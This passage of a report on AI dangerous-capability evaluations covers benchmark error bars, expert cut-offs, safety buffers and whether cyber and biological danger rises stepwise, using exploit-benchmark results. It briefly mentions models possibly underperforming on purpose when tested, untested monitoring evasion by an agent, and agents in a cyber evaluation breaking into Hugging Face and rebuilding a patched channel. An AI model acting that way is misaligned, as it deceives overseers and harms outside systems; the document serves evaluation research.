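| Faulty questions or grading | Usually down, but lenient grading pushes it up | Checks by independent experts |
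| Cut-off based on few experts | None on the score, but the cut-off may be too high or too low | More experts |
| Weak link between the test and the real ability | Up if the test is easier than the real task, down if it is too narrow | Tests that resemble the real task |

### Luck with the questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its designers could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays from the model's true rate, is

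standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

OpenAI's tacit knowledge test has 60 questions and a cut-off of 80 percent, or 48 correct answers. The standard error of a score near the cut-off is 5.2 points. A model that would get 75 percent of all such questions right reaches the cut-off about 23 percent of the time, and one that would get 85 percent right falls short about 11 percent of the time. Quadrupling the number of questions to 240 would halve the standard error, and the 75 percent model would then reach the cut-off about 4 percent of the time.

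Asking each question several times helps less. It averages out the variation between runs, but the developer may still have picked unusually easy or hard questions. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. Four attempts at each question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. On a 60-question test, the standard error would fall from 6.5 points to 3.7 at best.

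The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times what the formula gave. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has a similar structure, with three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. If all 156 questions were independent, the standard error of Astra's raw score would be 4.0 points. If Astra always got all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the standard error would be 6.9 points. The score is 12 points above the cut-off, which is three standard errors under the first assumption but fewer than two under the second.

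The usual confidence intervals are also less reliable on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The usual method also breaks down at the extremes, because a model that fails every question gets a standard error of zero, as if nothing were uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, and the Wilson interval for that result runs from 0 to 35 percent, so the seven failures are weak evidence that Astra can't solve such challenges at all. For its 32 successes on OpenAI's 41 debugging tasks, the interval runs from 63 to 88 percent.

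A comparison of two models is more precise if both answer the same questions, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. If each model's score has a standard error of 5.2 points, the standard error of the difference is 7.3 points when their results are uncorrelated and, by Miller's formula, 5.2 points when the correlation is 0.5. Developers who rate a new model by comparing it with an old one can gain this precision only if they compare the results question by question.

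### Luck with the experts

A cut-off based on human performance is an estimate. OpenAI set the one for TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. If those experts were a random sample of their profession, there would be a 7 percent chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 scored below the profession's true 80th percentile. The 12 scores alone therefore can't provide a 95 percent confidence interval with an upper limit. The range from the seventh-lowest score to the highest, the upper half of the group, contains the true value with 91 percent confidence.

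The virology test allows a rough estimate of this uncertainty, because the experts' average and 78th percentile on it fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the 12 TroubleshootingBench experts' scores varied as much, the cut-off of 36.4 percent would have a standard error of almost 5 points, and the true 80th percentile could be from about 27 to 46 percent.

Astra failed only one of the four High tests, ProtocolQA, which was also the result closest to its cut-off after the adjustment for refusals. Astra scored 8.6 points below the cut-off, which was based on 19 experts. Assuming the same spread of expert scores, the standard error of that gap is about 6 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. Passing this fourth test would not have changed OpenAI's verdict, since it would only have added support for the High rating.

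Luck with the experts, unlike luck with the questions, doesn't change from one model to the next. If the 12 experts happened to be unusually good, the cut-off is too high for every model that OpenAI compares with it, and testing more models won't reveal the mistake.

### Errors that push in one direction

Incomplete elicitation can cause far larger errors than sampling. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. When another team, Project Naptime, gave GPT-4 Turbo better supporting software, the model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts.

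Removing a model's refusals should bring its score closer to its true ability, but it can also make the model less capable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that models with safeguards sometimes outscore versions without them, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals makes the model worse at other things. A model may also deliberately underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

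Faulty tests usually lower scores too. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, could not accurately trace which flaw an attack had used, which limited how high a model could score. It also retired a test of research questions, partly because some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. If a tenth of a test's questions are unsolvable, a perfect model scores 90 percent, and a model must solve almost nine tenths of the solvable questions to reach a cut-off of 80 percent.

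Leaked answers and lenient grading inflate scores. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that leaked problems may have inflated its estimate of how well Astra does mathematics without writing out its reasoning. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI models used as graders give higher marks to models from their own family.

A test can understate or overstate the ability it is meant to measure. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that answers 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but attackers don't choose their tasks from a question set. They may find an approach that the testers never considered. Written tests of laboratory knowledge may overstate how much a model helps a novice.

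### Showing a capability and ruling it out

Ruling a capability out takes a different kind of test from showing that it is present, because a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems on which undergraduates score 60 percent. The test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a score below 60 percent is strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it, and further tests are needed. A very hard test can show convincingly that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.

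Under their standard, developers should state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, whether they chose those scores before testing, a measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they differed noticeably from it.

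Even when a test measures the real ability well, the verdict depends on whether the developer requires proof of danger or proof of safety. On the 60-question test, a model's whole 95 percent Wilson interval is above 80 percent if it answers at least 55 questions correctly, and below 80 percent if it answers 41 or fewer correctly. With 42 to 54 correct answers, the interval includes 80 percent, so the result proves neither. A developer who requires proof of danger would restrict models with 55 or more correct answers, while one who requires proof of safety would restrict those with 42 or more. A developer who takes the score at face value would restrict models with 48 or more. The table shows how often each developer would restrict a model.

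| Model's true rate | Demands proof of danger | Takes the score at face value | Demands proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Under 0.1% | 6% | 56% |
| 75% | 0.1% | 23% | 85% |
| 80% | 1% | 58% | 98% |
| 85% | 10% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 44% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that restricts a model only when the test proves it dangerous will fail to restrict a model 5 points above the cut-off nine times out of ten. If the developer instead restricts every model that the test doesn't prove safe, it will restrict more than half of the models that are 10 points below the cut-off. A longer test would reduce both kinds of mistake, but the developer would still have to decide what to do with results that prove neither danger nor safety.

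When OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber capabilities, it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it had concluded the night before, after a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company had not yet classified Astra as Critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out, but it tightened its controls anyway. It isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

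On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence that Astra might meet the threshold as preliminary. On September 1, after the attacks on a browser and an operating system described above, OpenAI concluded that it did. If the company had waited for that proof, it would have kept the old controls for another 25 days while its staff continued to develop the model.

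This case shows that a precautionary verdict can come in time, but not how often such verdicts are unnecessary. Estimating that would also require cases in which a developer at first couldn't rule out a capability but later did. Precaution also has drawbacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

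Earlier precautionary decisions were less conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons risks, but it released the model with those safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them. OpenAI strengthened its biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level. In September 2026 it was still treating Astra as High in biology only as a precaution. A provisional verdict can last for years when no experiment can settle the matter.

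### How large should a safety buffer be?

An alert threshold sits below a capability threshold, and the gap between them is a safety buffer that also allows for error. Google designs its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before its next assessment. An alert threshold can be based on expert opinion as well as test results.

The buffer has to cover both progress between assessments and measurement error. Suppose that a capability threshold corresponds to 80 percent on a 60-question test, that models gain 4 points a month, and that the developer tests every six months. Progress alone requires a buffer of 24 points. To be 95 percent sure of noticing a model that is 24 points below the capability threshold, the developer needs roughly another 11 points for sampling error, which puts the alert threshold at 45 percent. Testing every three months would let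 the developer raise the alert threshold to about 57 percent, which would reduce false alarms. Under Google's framework, if progress speeds up and the buffer becomes too small, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical capability level (CCL) and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. But if Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and that the model is still "distant from a CCL", it may update the alert threshold instead. Alert thresholds are based on imperfect tests, and if every new model reaches one without coming near the real danger, the alert is no longer useful. But Google makes this judgment after seeing the result, and its framework doesn't define "distant" or limit how often the threshold may move. A developer that misjudged the distance could therefore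 remove the warning meant to protect against such mistakes. Requiring a harder test or an outside assessor's agreement before each change would reduce that risk.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that buffers are reliable. A buffer works only if milder abilities appear well before dangerous ones and testers notice the milder ones in time. The gap may be smaller than expected, or the same improvement may produce both at the same time. Better supporting software could also improve both at once. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 66 points without any change to the model, which would have been enough to cross the 35-point buffer in the example above.

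Testers may also lack good tests for the higher levels of danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) examines this possibility in a theoretical model. If testers could not afford to develop new tests, the detection rate might drop to 0.1 above a certain level. In the model, a drop that large causes testers to miss the crossing of the danger threshold entirely about 10 percent of the time in the better of two scenarios and 40 percent in the worse.

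### What more testing cannot settle

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that evaluations can show what a model can do. They also think evaluations can in principle measure the risk of misuse, provided that the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. Testers can gain an advantage by using versions of the model that don't refuse requests or by training it further, but they lose that advantage if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Testers are more likely to outperform amateur attackers than they are to outperform states.

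According to Barnett and Thiergart, no amount of testing of the present kind can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities or reliably predict what future models will do. They consider risks from a model acting on its own even harder to assess, because the model might use abilities that no human tester had found. Testers also can't look for a danger that nobody has thought of.

Two years later, OpenAI still describes its results for Astra as a lower bound. But Barnett and Thiergart also suggested that future models might need less specialised software to show what they can do, and Astra fits that expectation. It ran on OpenAI's standard software for coding agents in the browser experiment, and it got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. A hidden gain as large as GPT-4 Turbo's may be less likely with such models. This is less reassuring when a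 model fails a test, and time still limits what testers can find. The AI Security Institute, for example, could not complete its tests of how well Astra evades monitoring when acting as an agent.

For AI research, Google partly avoids the problem by using its own rate of progress as evidence. This assumes that outsiders won't put much more effort than Google into using its models to speed up AI research. The same reasoning doesn't apply to weapons or cyberattacks, because Google's staff don't do the attackers' work every day.

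Barnett and Thiergart argued that checking a model after training may be too late if it can cause harm during training or internal use. Their argument grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm happened during the evaluation, so a more accurate score at the end would not have prevented it. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some training, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its controls.

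### Would a score with an interval do better?

A developer could publish a score with an interval instead of a sharp verdict. A model that answered 45 of 60 questions correctly would score 75 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval from 63 to 84 percent. Readers would learn more from this than from "below the threshold", since they could see that the model may well be above it. But the developer would still have to decide whether to restrict the model.

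The interval can inform that decision if the developer also says how bad each mistake would be. Bowyer and colleagues describe a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating every true rate as equally likely. After 45 correct answers, it gives a 15 percent chance that the model's true rate is at least 80 percent. If missing a dangerous model is R times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should restrict the model when

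probability that it is above the threshold > 1 / (1 + R)

If a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary restriction, the limit is 10 percent. The developer should then restrict a model with 45 correct answers but not one with 44, for which the probability is 9 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the limit would be 50 percent and restrictions would start at 49. The calculation produces another gate, but its position depends on how bad each mistake is as well as on the original cut-off of 48.

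Without such a rule, an interval mainly postpones the decision, and a developer under commercial pressure can keep asking for more evidence. OpenAI avoided this in its August announcement by applying the tighter controls while testing continued. Some safeguards can vary in strength, such as the share of suspicious sessions that staff review, and a developer can strengthen these gradually as the probability rises. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has no intermediate option.

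The calculation also accounts only for luck with the questions, not for the uncertain cut-off, poor elicitation or the weak link between the test and real attacks, so the probability of 15 percent is more precise than the evidence justifies. Ten times as many questions would have made the interval for GPT-4 Turbo's first score much narrower, but still centered near 5 percent.

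## Does danger jump at a threshold or rise with every gain?

Whether a gate or a score works better depends on how harm grows with a model's ability, so a developer can measure ability precisely and still choose the wrong one. If an attack stays impossible until a model supplies the last thing attackers lack, earlier gains do no harm, and a gate set at that point misses none. If every gain lets a few more attackers succeed, a gate leaves out the harm below its cut-off, which a score can count.

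The case for a gate is that a severe attack has many necessary parts. Someone who can't do the laboratory work for a weapon can't make it, however good their design is. The case for a score is that attackers lack different things, so a gain that is useless to one may be enough for another. Gains can also help attackers who already succeed. If a model halves the time a ransomware gang spends on each victim, the gang can attack twice as many, even though the model has given it no new ability.

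### Ten steps in a row

The simplest model of an attack is a chain of n steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(attack succeeds) = pⁿ

If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds 11 percent of the time when p is 0.8, 35 percent at 0.9, 60 percent at 0.95 and 90 percent at 0.99. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples the attacker's chances. A small percentage increase in p raises the attack's success rate by about ten times that percentage. A tester who recorded only completed attacks would see few successes until p was high, since the success rate is 0.1 percent when p is 0.5 and only 3 percent at 0.7.

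Danger rises steeply with ability, but it doesn't jump. Suppose the chance of completing a step follows the S-shaped curve σ from Epoch AI's index, with a slope of 1. Success on a single step then rises from 10 to 90 percent over 4.4 units of ability. The same rise takes 3.2 units for a chain of ten equally hard steps and 3.1 for a chain of a hundred, and adding further steps hardly shortens it. Lengthening the chain has a larger effect on how much ability a model needs. A model has an even chance of completing one step when its ability equals the step's difficulty, but for the same chance of completing a chain, its ability must be 2.6 units above that difficulty for ten steps and 5.0 units above it for a hundred.

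The steps of real attacks aren't equally hard. If nine steps succeed 99 percent of the time and the tenth only 1 percent, the whole attack succeeds 0.9 percent of the time. Raising the tenth step to 50 percent raises the attack's success rate to 46 percent. While the tenth step stays at 1 percent, improving the other nine makes little difference. Raising them all from 90 to 99 percent raises the attack's success rate only from 0.4 to 0.9 percent.

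This supports measuring the bottleneck separately, but it isn't enough to justify a gate. Danger jumps only if models gain the missing skill suddenly. If successive models complete the tenth step 1, 10, 30 and 60 percent of the time, the danger rises just as gradually.

### Many attackers, many attempts

The chain describes one attacker, but a developer is usually concerned about everyone who might use the model. In an invented example, an attack requires ten skills or resources. Two groups lack one of them, 20 lack two, 200 lack three and 2,000 lack four. Each group faces a strict gate, because it can do nothing until it has all ten, but the overall danger rises with every gain in the model's capability. A model that can supply any one missing item enables two groups, one that can supply any two enables 22, any three 222, and any four 2,222.

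If all 2,222 groups lacked the same single skill, the number able to carry out an attack would go from zero to 2,222 as soon as a model supplied it. The curve for the whole population depends on what each attacker lacks, so a gate fits best where attackers lack the same thing. OpenAI assumes such a shared gap among novices, namely that they mainly lack tacit laboratory skill. A shared gap is less plausible in cybercrime, where attackers range from hobbyists to state agencies.

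Repeated attempts and human help also change the curve. The table applies them to the chain of ten steps.

| Chance of completing each step | One attempt at the attack | At least one success in ten attempts | Up to three tries at each step | A human reliably does five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 25% | 76% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 68% | 92% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 99% | 99% | 59% |
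| 0.95 | 60% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 0.99 | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Retries move the steep part of the curve to lower levels of ability. A developer might set a gate at a success rate of 0.9 per step because a single attempt at all ten steps then succeeds about a third of the time. But an attacker who can try each step three times succeeds more often than that at 0.6. Human help makes the curve flatter because fewer steps depend on the model. If the model has to do only five of the steps, a 1% relative gain on each one produces a relative gain of about 5% overall, instead of 10%.

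A laboratory experiment that CSIS describes shows that an attacker with enough resources might not need a very reliable model. Researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 that worked. The success rate of about 5 percent was enough because the laboratory could test hundreds of candidates. Someone with materials for only one attempt would probably have got no working virus from the same models.

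Retries can also narrow the gap between models, as they did for Models A and B. OpenAI reports that Astra's average success rate on Irregular's ten long attack exercises was more than double that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol solved six of the exercises at least once, compared with Astra's nine, so an attacker with time for several attempts would have gained less by switching from Sol to Astra than one with time for only a single attempt.

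The table overstates the effect of retries if a model keeps failing a step for the same reason, or if an alert defender doesn't allow another attempt.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. The completion rate therefore rose from zero to 30 percent, but the step counts show that the earlier model was already getting halfway through on average.

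These figures allow a rough check of the chain model. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3 percent per step. Opus 4.6 would then have finished about 22 percent of its attempts, but it finished none of the ten. This could be bad luck, which would have a 9 percent chance of happening. A more natural explanation is that some of the later steps are much harder than average, which would be the kind of bottleneck that favours a gate.

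The first finished attack is weak evidence that the underlying skill jumped, because Mythos Preview may be only slightly more reliable than Opus 4.6 at each step. In the simple chain, finishing 3 of 10 attempts requires 96.3 percent reliability per step, one percentage point more than the estimate for Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the completion rate precisely. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of finished attacks runs from 11 to 60 percent, which corresponds to between 93 and 98 percent reliability per step.

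The 16 steps also have no obvious meaning for an attacker. A criminal who gets halfway through a network might have passwords worth selling, or nothing of value. Counting steps scores both situations the same, and it gives an easy step as much weight as the one where most attempts fail. Success in a simulation doesn't establish how often an attack would work against a company whose staff respond to it.

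On a continuous measure, progress has been more regular. According to CSIS, the institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. Two months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, completing a whole attack chain outside a simulation, from exploiting an unknown flaw to obtaining data. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had earlier patched the flaws the agents were using to communicate, but the agents recreated their channel within days. The incident proves that such attacks are possible, but their success rate is unknown because nobody has a count of comparable attempts.

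### Is the jump only in the metric?

A few years earlier, researchers argued over a similar question about language models in general. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a test might count a five-digit answer as correct only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 60 to 90 percent, its share of correct answers rises from 8 to 59 percent. Scoring each digit separately makes the same improvement look gradual.

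That explains some jumps in test results, but a jump in the score can still reflect a jump in danger. If an attack does no harm until it is complete, an all-or-nothing score measures the harm more closely, while a score with partial credit is better for predicting when the harm will become possible. Partial credit also lets testers check whether a gap between models disappears once intermediate steps are counted.

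*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides such a check. Astra later scored 100 percent on this benchmark, which gives a model the published repair for each of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model can earn up to 16 points for successive achievements, grouped into five tiers that run from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. The sandbox, a defence that confines the effects of a flaw to one area of memory, is an important barrier along the way. The table shows the number of flaws on which selected models earned at least one point in each tier, except that the last column counts only flaws where the model ran the attacker's code. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

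| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

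Five of these six models never ran the attacker's code, so partial credit shows differences that a pass-or-fail test would hide. But a gap remains at the sandbox. GPT-5.5 got past it on 2 of the 13 flaws (15 percent) where it had gained some control inside it, and Mythos Preview did so on 21 of 35 (60 percent). The models differ far less in their ability to reach the faulty code.

Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview meets no boundary on the 21 flaws where it got past the sandbox, but this is partly circular because they had already excluded the flaws where it didn't. Across all 41 flaws, Mythos Preview's largest drop in successes also came at the sandbox, where GPT-5.5, Gemini and Opus 4.7 mostly stopped. The sandbox is therefore a real bottleneck, but models get past it at different rates rather than always or never. The results also cover only nine models, and one of intermediate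 ability might have filled the gap between them.

How a tester combines partial credits also matters. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any attempt runs the attacker's code, gives the share of the 16 points earned otherwise, and averages over the 41 flaws. A model that earned eight points on every flaw but never completed an attack would score 50 percent. A model that completed attacks on 18 flaws and earned only the two points for reaching the faulty code on the rest would score 51 percent. Their averages are almost the same, although only the second model can take over a browser engine.

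Even the direction of a change can depend on which tier a tester counts. Lee and Brumley repeated the tests with coaching, in which the software reminded a model to submit partial work or to keep going. With coaching, Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21, but it ran the attacker's code on 16 instead of 18. GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but got past it on one instead of two. The smaller differences may be due to chance. A tester who gave partial credit might conclude that coaching made both models more dangerous, but one who counted only completed attacks would not.

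### A smooth curve from strict tests

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives no credit for partial progress. The benchmark contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. A model succeeds only if it uses its assigned flaw to run code it should not be able to run. Each model had one two-hour attempt per flaw. The researchers first tested the models with standard defences off, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

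| Model | Any flaw, defences off | Assigned flaw, defences off | Assigned flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Each task is a strict gate, but the tasks differ in difficulty, so the totals rise gradually. The same happens across a population of attackers who face different obstacles. A strict test can therefore show a jump when it covers one target and a steady rise when it covers many. Which result is relevant depends on whether the threat model concerns one particular system or any system an attacker can find.

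Turning the defences on widened the gaps between models, as expected when an attack needs more steps. Mythos Preview solved 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 with the defences off and 2.1 times as many with them on. Its lead over GPT-5.4 grew from about 3 times to 15 times. With the defences on, Mythos Preview still solved 17 of the 38 V8 tasks it had solved without them, and GPT-5.5 still solved 3 of its 27, which fits Lee and Brumley's finding that the sandbox stops most models. Some of the drop may be bad luck on the second attempt, since Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks that each model had solved the first time.

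The gap between the two models also depends on the requirement to use the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 broke into 90 more targets by another route and Mythos Preview into 69, and counting these nearly closes the gap. The requirement makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but a criminal wouldn't care which flaw worked.

More time mainly helped the stronger model. With a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its 15 or so successes within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones after two hours. Retries and extra time help only if a model has some chance of success to begin with. Attackers can also combine models. All the runs together solved 239 tasks, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours.

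Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out meaningful partial results, and warn that sophisticated attackers could turn a model's unfinished attempt into a working attack. ExploitBench gives partial credit, which makes it a better guide to the danger from such attackers. Neither benchmark measures actual harm, which also depends on finding a victim and avoiding detection.

Together, the cyber results support a steep but graded rise in danger. A developer worried about one well-defended browser has good reason to set a gate at sandbox escape, but one worried about software in general would miss a large increase in danger by waiting for models to defeat the hardest targets.

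### What the laboratory trial could detect

In biology, the best evidence on whether help with separate tasks adds up to a completed project is the 153-participant randomised trial mentioned earlier, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the group with AI models, 5.2 percent (4 of 77) completed the main multistage task, compared with 6.6 percent (5 of 76) of those who had only the internet. But the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical individual task about 1.4-fold, though the interval around that estimate included no improvement.

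A gate on completing the whole task would have shown no uplift, while a score based on the separate tasks would have shown some. The trial was too small to show which result is right. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, so AI could have nearly doubled the rate. If AI had exactly doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have produced a statistically significant difference only a little more than a quarter of the time.

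The chain model makes one optimistic reading of the 1.4-fold estimate unlikely. If completion depended on three independent tasks and AI raised the success rate on each 1.4-fold, completion would have risen by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7, to roughly 18 percent. The actual figure of 5.2 percent is hard to reconcile with that. Either the uplift per task was smaller, or AI helped least with the tasks that stopped most people. In the second case, those tasks would be a bottleneck, and gains on the others would have little effect until a model could help with the bottleneck.

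The trial only compared people with and without AI models, and two data points aren't enough to distinguish a jump from a gradual rise. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with several models of increasing ability. They would also need participants with different amounts of training, because an experienced biologist may be held back by something different from what holds back a novice.

### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

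Instead of choosing between a jump and a steady rise in advance, researchers can try to estimate the curve. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed quantitative risk models for this purpose. They begin with a benchmark result, ask experts what it implies for each part of an attack, and calculate the expected damage. The basic formula in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, is

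expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of each step, because the attacker has to complete every step in the risk model. The steps need not be independent, since the experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the attacker has completed the previous one.

An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows how a benchmark score enters the calculation. It considered a criminal group that attacks a large company and has to create and install malicious software as one step. Forecasters had estimated the group's chance of success at this step at 25 percent without AI. Cybersecurity experts then reviewed five exercises from the benchmark Cybench that had taken the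 fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each exercise, they estimated the group's chance of success at the same step if that exercise was the hardest its AI model could solve. Their estimates were 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

To convert these estimates into expected harm, suppose, using four invented figures, that 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that the other steps all succeed in 10 percent of attempts, and that each successful attack costs $1 million. Without AI, the expected harm is 10 × 20 × 0.25 × 0.10 × $1 million, or $5 million a year. It rises to $6 million to $7 million with the models of early 2025, and to $8 million to $13 million with a model that solves the hardest exercises. If that model also doubled the number of attempts, the expected harm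 would be $16 million to $26 million.

A developer can use such a calculation to see what a gate leaves out. In this example, harm begins to rise well before the model can solve the benchmark's hardest exercises, and it can keep rising after the model has solved them all, because the number of attempts has no natural maximum. The calculation also accounts for everything else an attack needs. If the other steps succeeded only 1 percent of the time, the same gain in ability would cause a tenth of the extra damage.

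The larger study applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by states. For seven of them, the models estimated that the best AI of 2025 increased the total harm. This came from more attackers or attempts in some cases and from better or more damaging attacks in others. The increases also did not follow the attackers' level of skill. These results are evidence against using a single gate for all cyberattacks, but the evidence is weak because the estimates are so uncertain. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

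The weakest assumption links a benchmark score to an attacker's chances of success. Murray and colleagues say that no objective data support this link, so the estimates rest on expert opinion. In the pilot, only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. In the larger study, nine experts assessed only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small companies. For the others, the researchers relied on five experts simulated by a language model. Where there were both human and simulated estimates, the humans predicted much larger increases in harm, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

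The method also partly determines the shape of the curve. In the pilot, researchers drew a smooth line through estimates for only five exercises, even though several experts had said that the two hardest were at a different level of complexity. In the larger study, the experts saw all the exercises ranked by difficulty, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this encouraged steadily rising estimates. The language model's estimates sometimes fell as the exercises got harder, which makes little sense if an AI that can solve the harder exercises can also solve the easier ones.

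The risk models treat each step as either a success or a failure, leave out improvements in defence, and assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. Researchers could relax these simplifications with more work, but replacing the experts' guesses is harder. Murray and colleagues would prefer controlled trials that compare attackers' success with and without AI, but they point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers attacking espionage targets. Trials can also test only existing models, while a developer needs to know where the risk curve turns upward before it builds a model that reaches that point.

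## Which dangerous capabilities have ceilings?

A risk curve that turns upward at one level of ability may flatten at a higher one. If it flattens soon after the rise, a developer may need only one gate, because models far past it are hardly more dangerous than models just past it. If the curve keeps rising, a single gate puts models with very different levels of risk in the same category.

Three kinds of ceiling can look like the flat part of the curve. If a model correctly guesses all 50 passwords in a test, it has reached a test ceiling, because a better guesser would also score 50. Once a thief has used the model to log in to a bank account, a better guesser couldn't get any further in, so logging in has a task ceiling. The thief also can't take more than the account contains, which is an effect ceiling. The tester can remove the test ceiling by choosing longer passwords, but the other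 two would remain, so only they can help to justify a gate.

### Tests that have run out of room

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which a model proves it has broken in by retrieving hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives a score of 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had retired its internal set of these challenges and the CVE-Bench benchmark because models had saturated both. Scores on several other tests in the card are at or near the maximum.

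| Test | State in September 2026 | Why a better model might look no better |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Astra scored 100% | No points remain |
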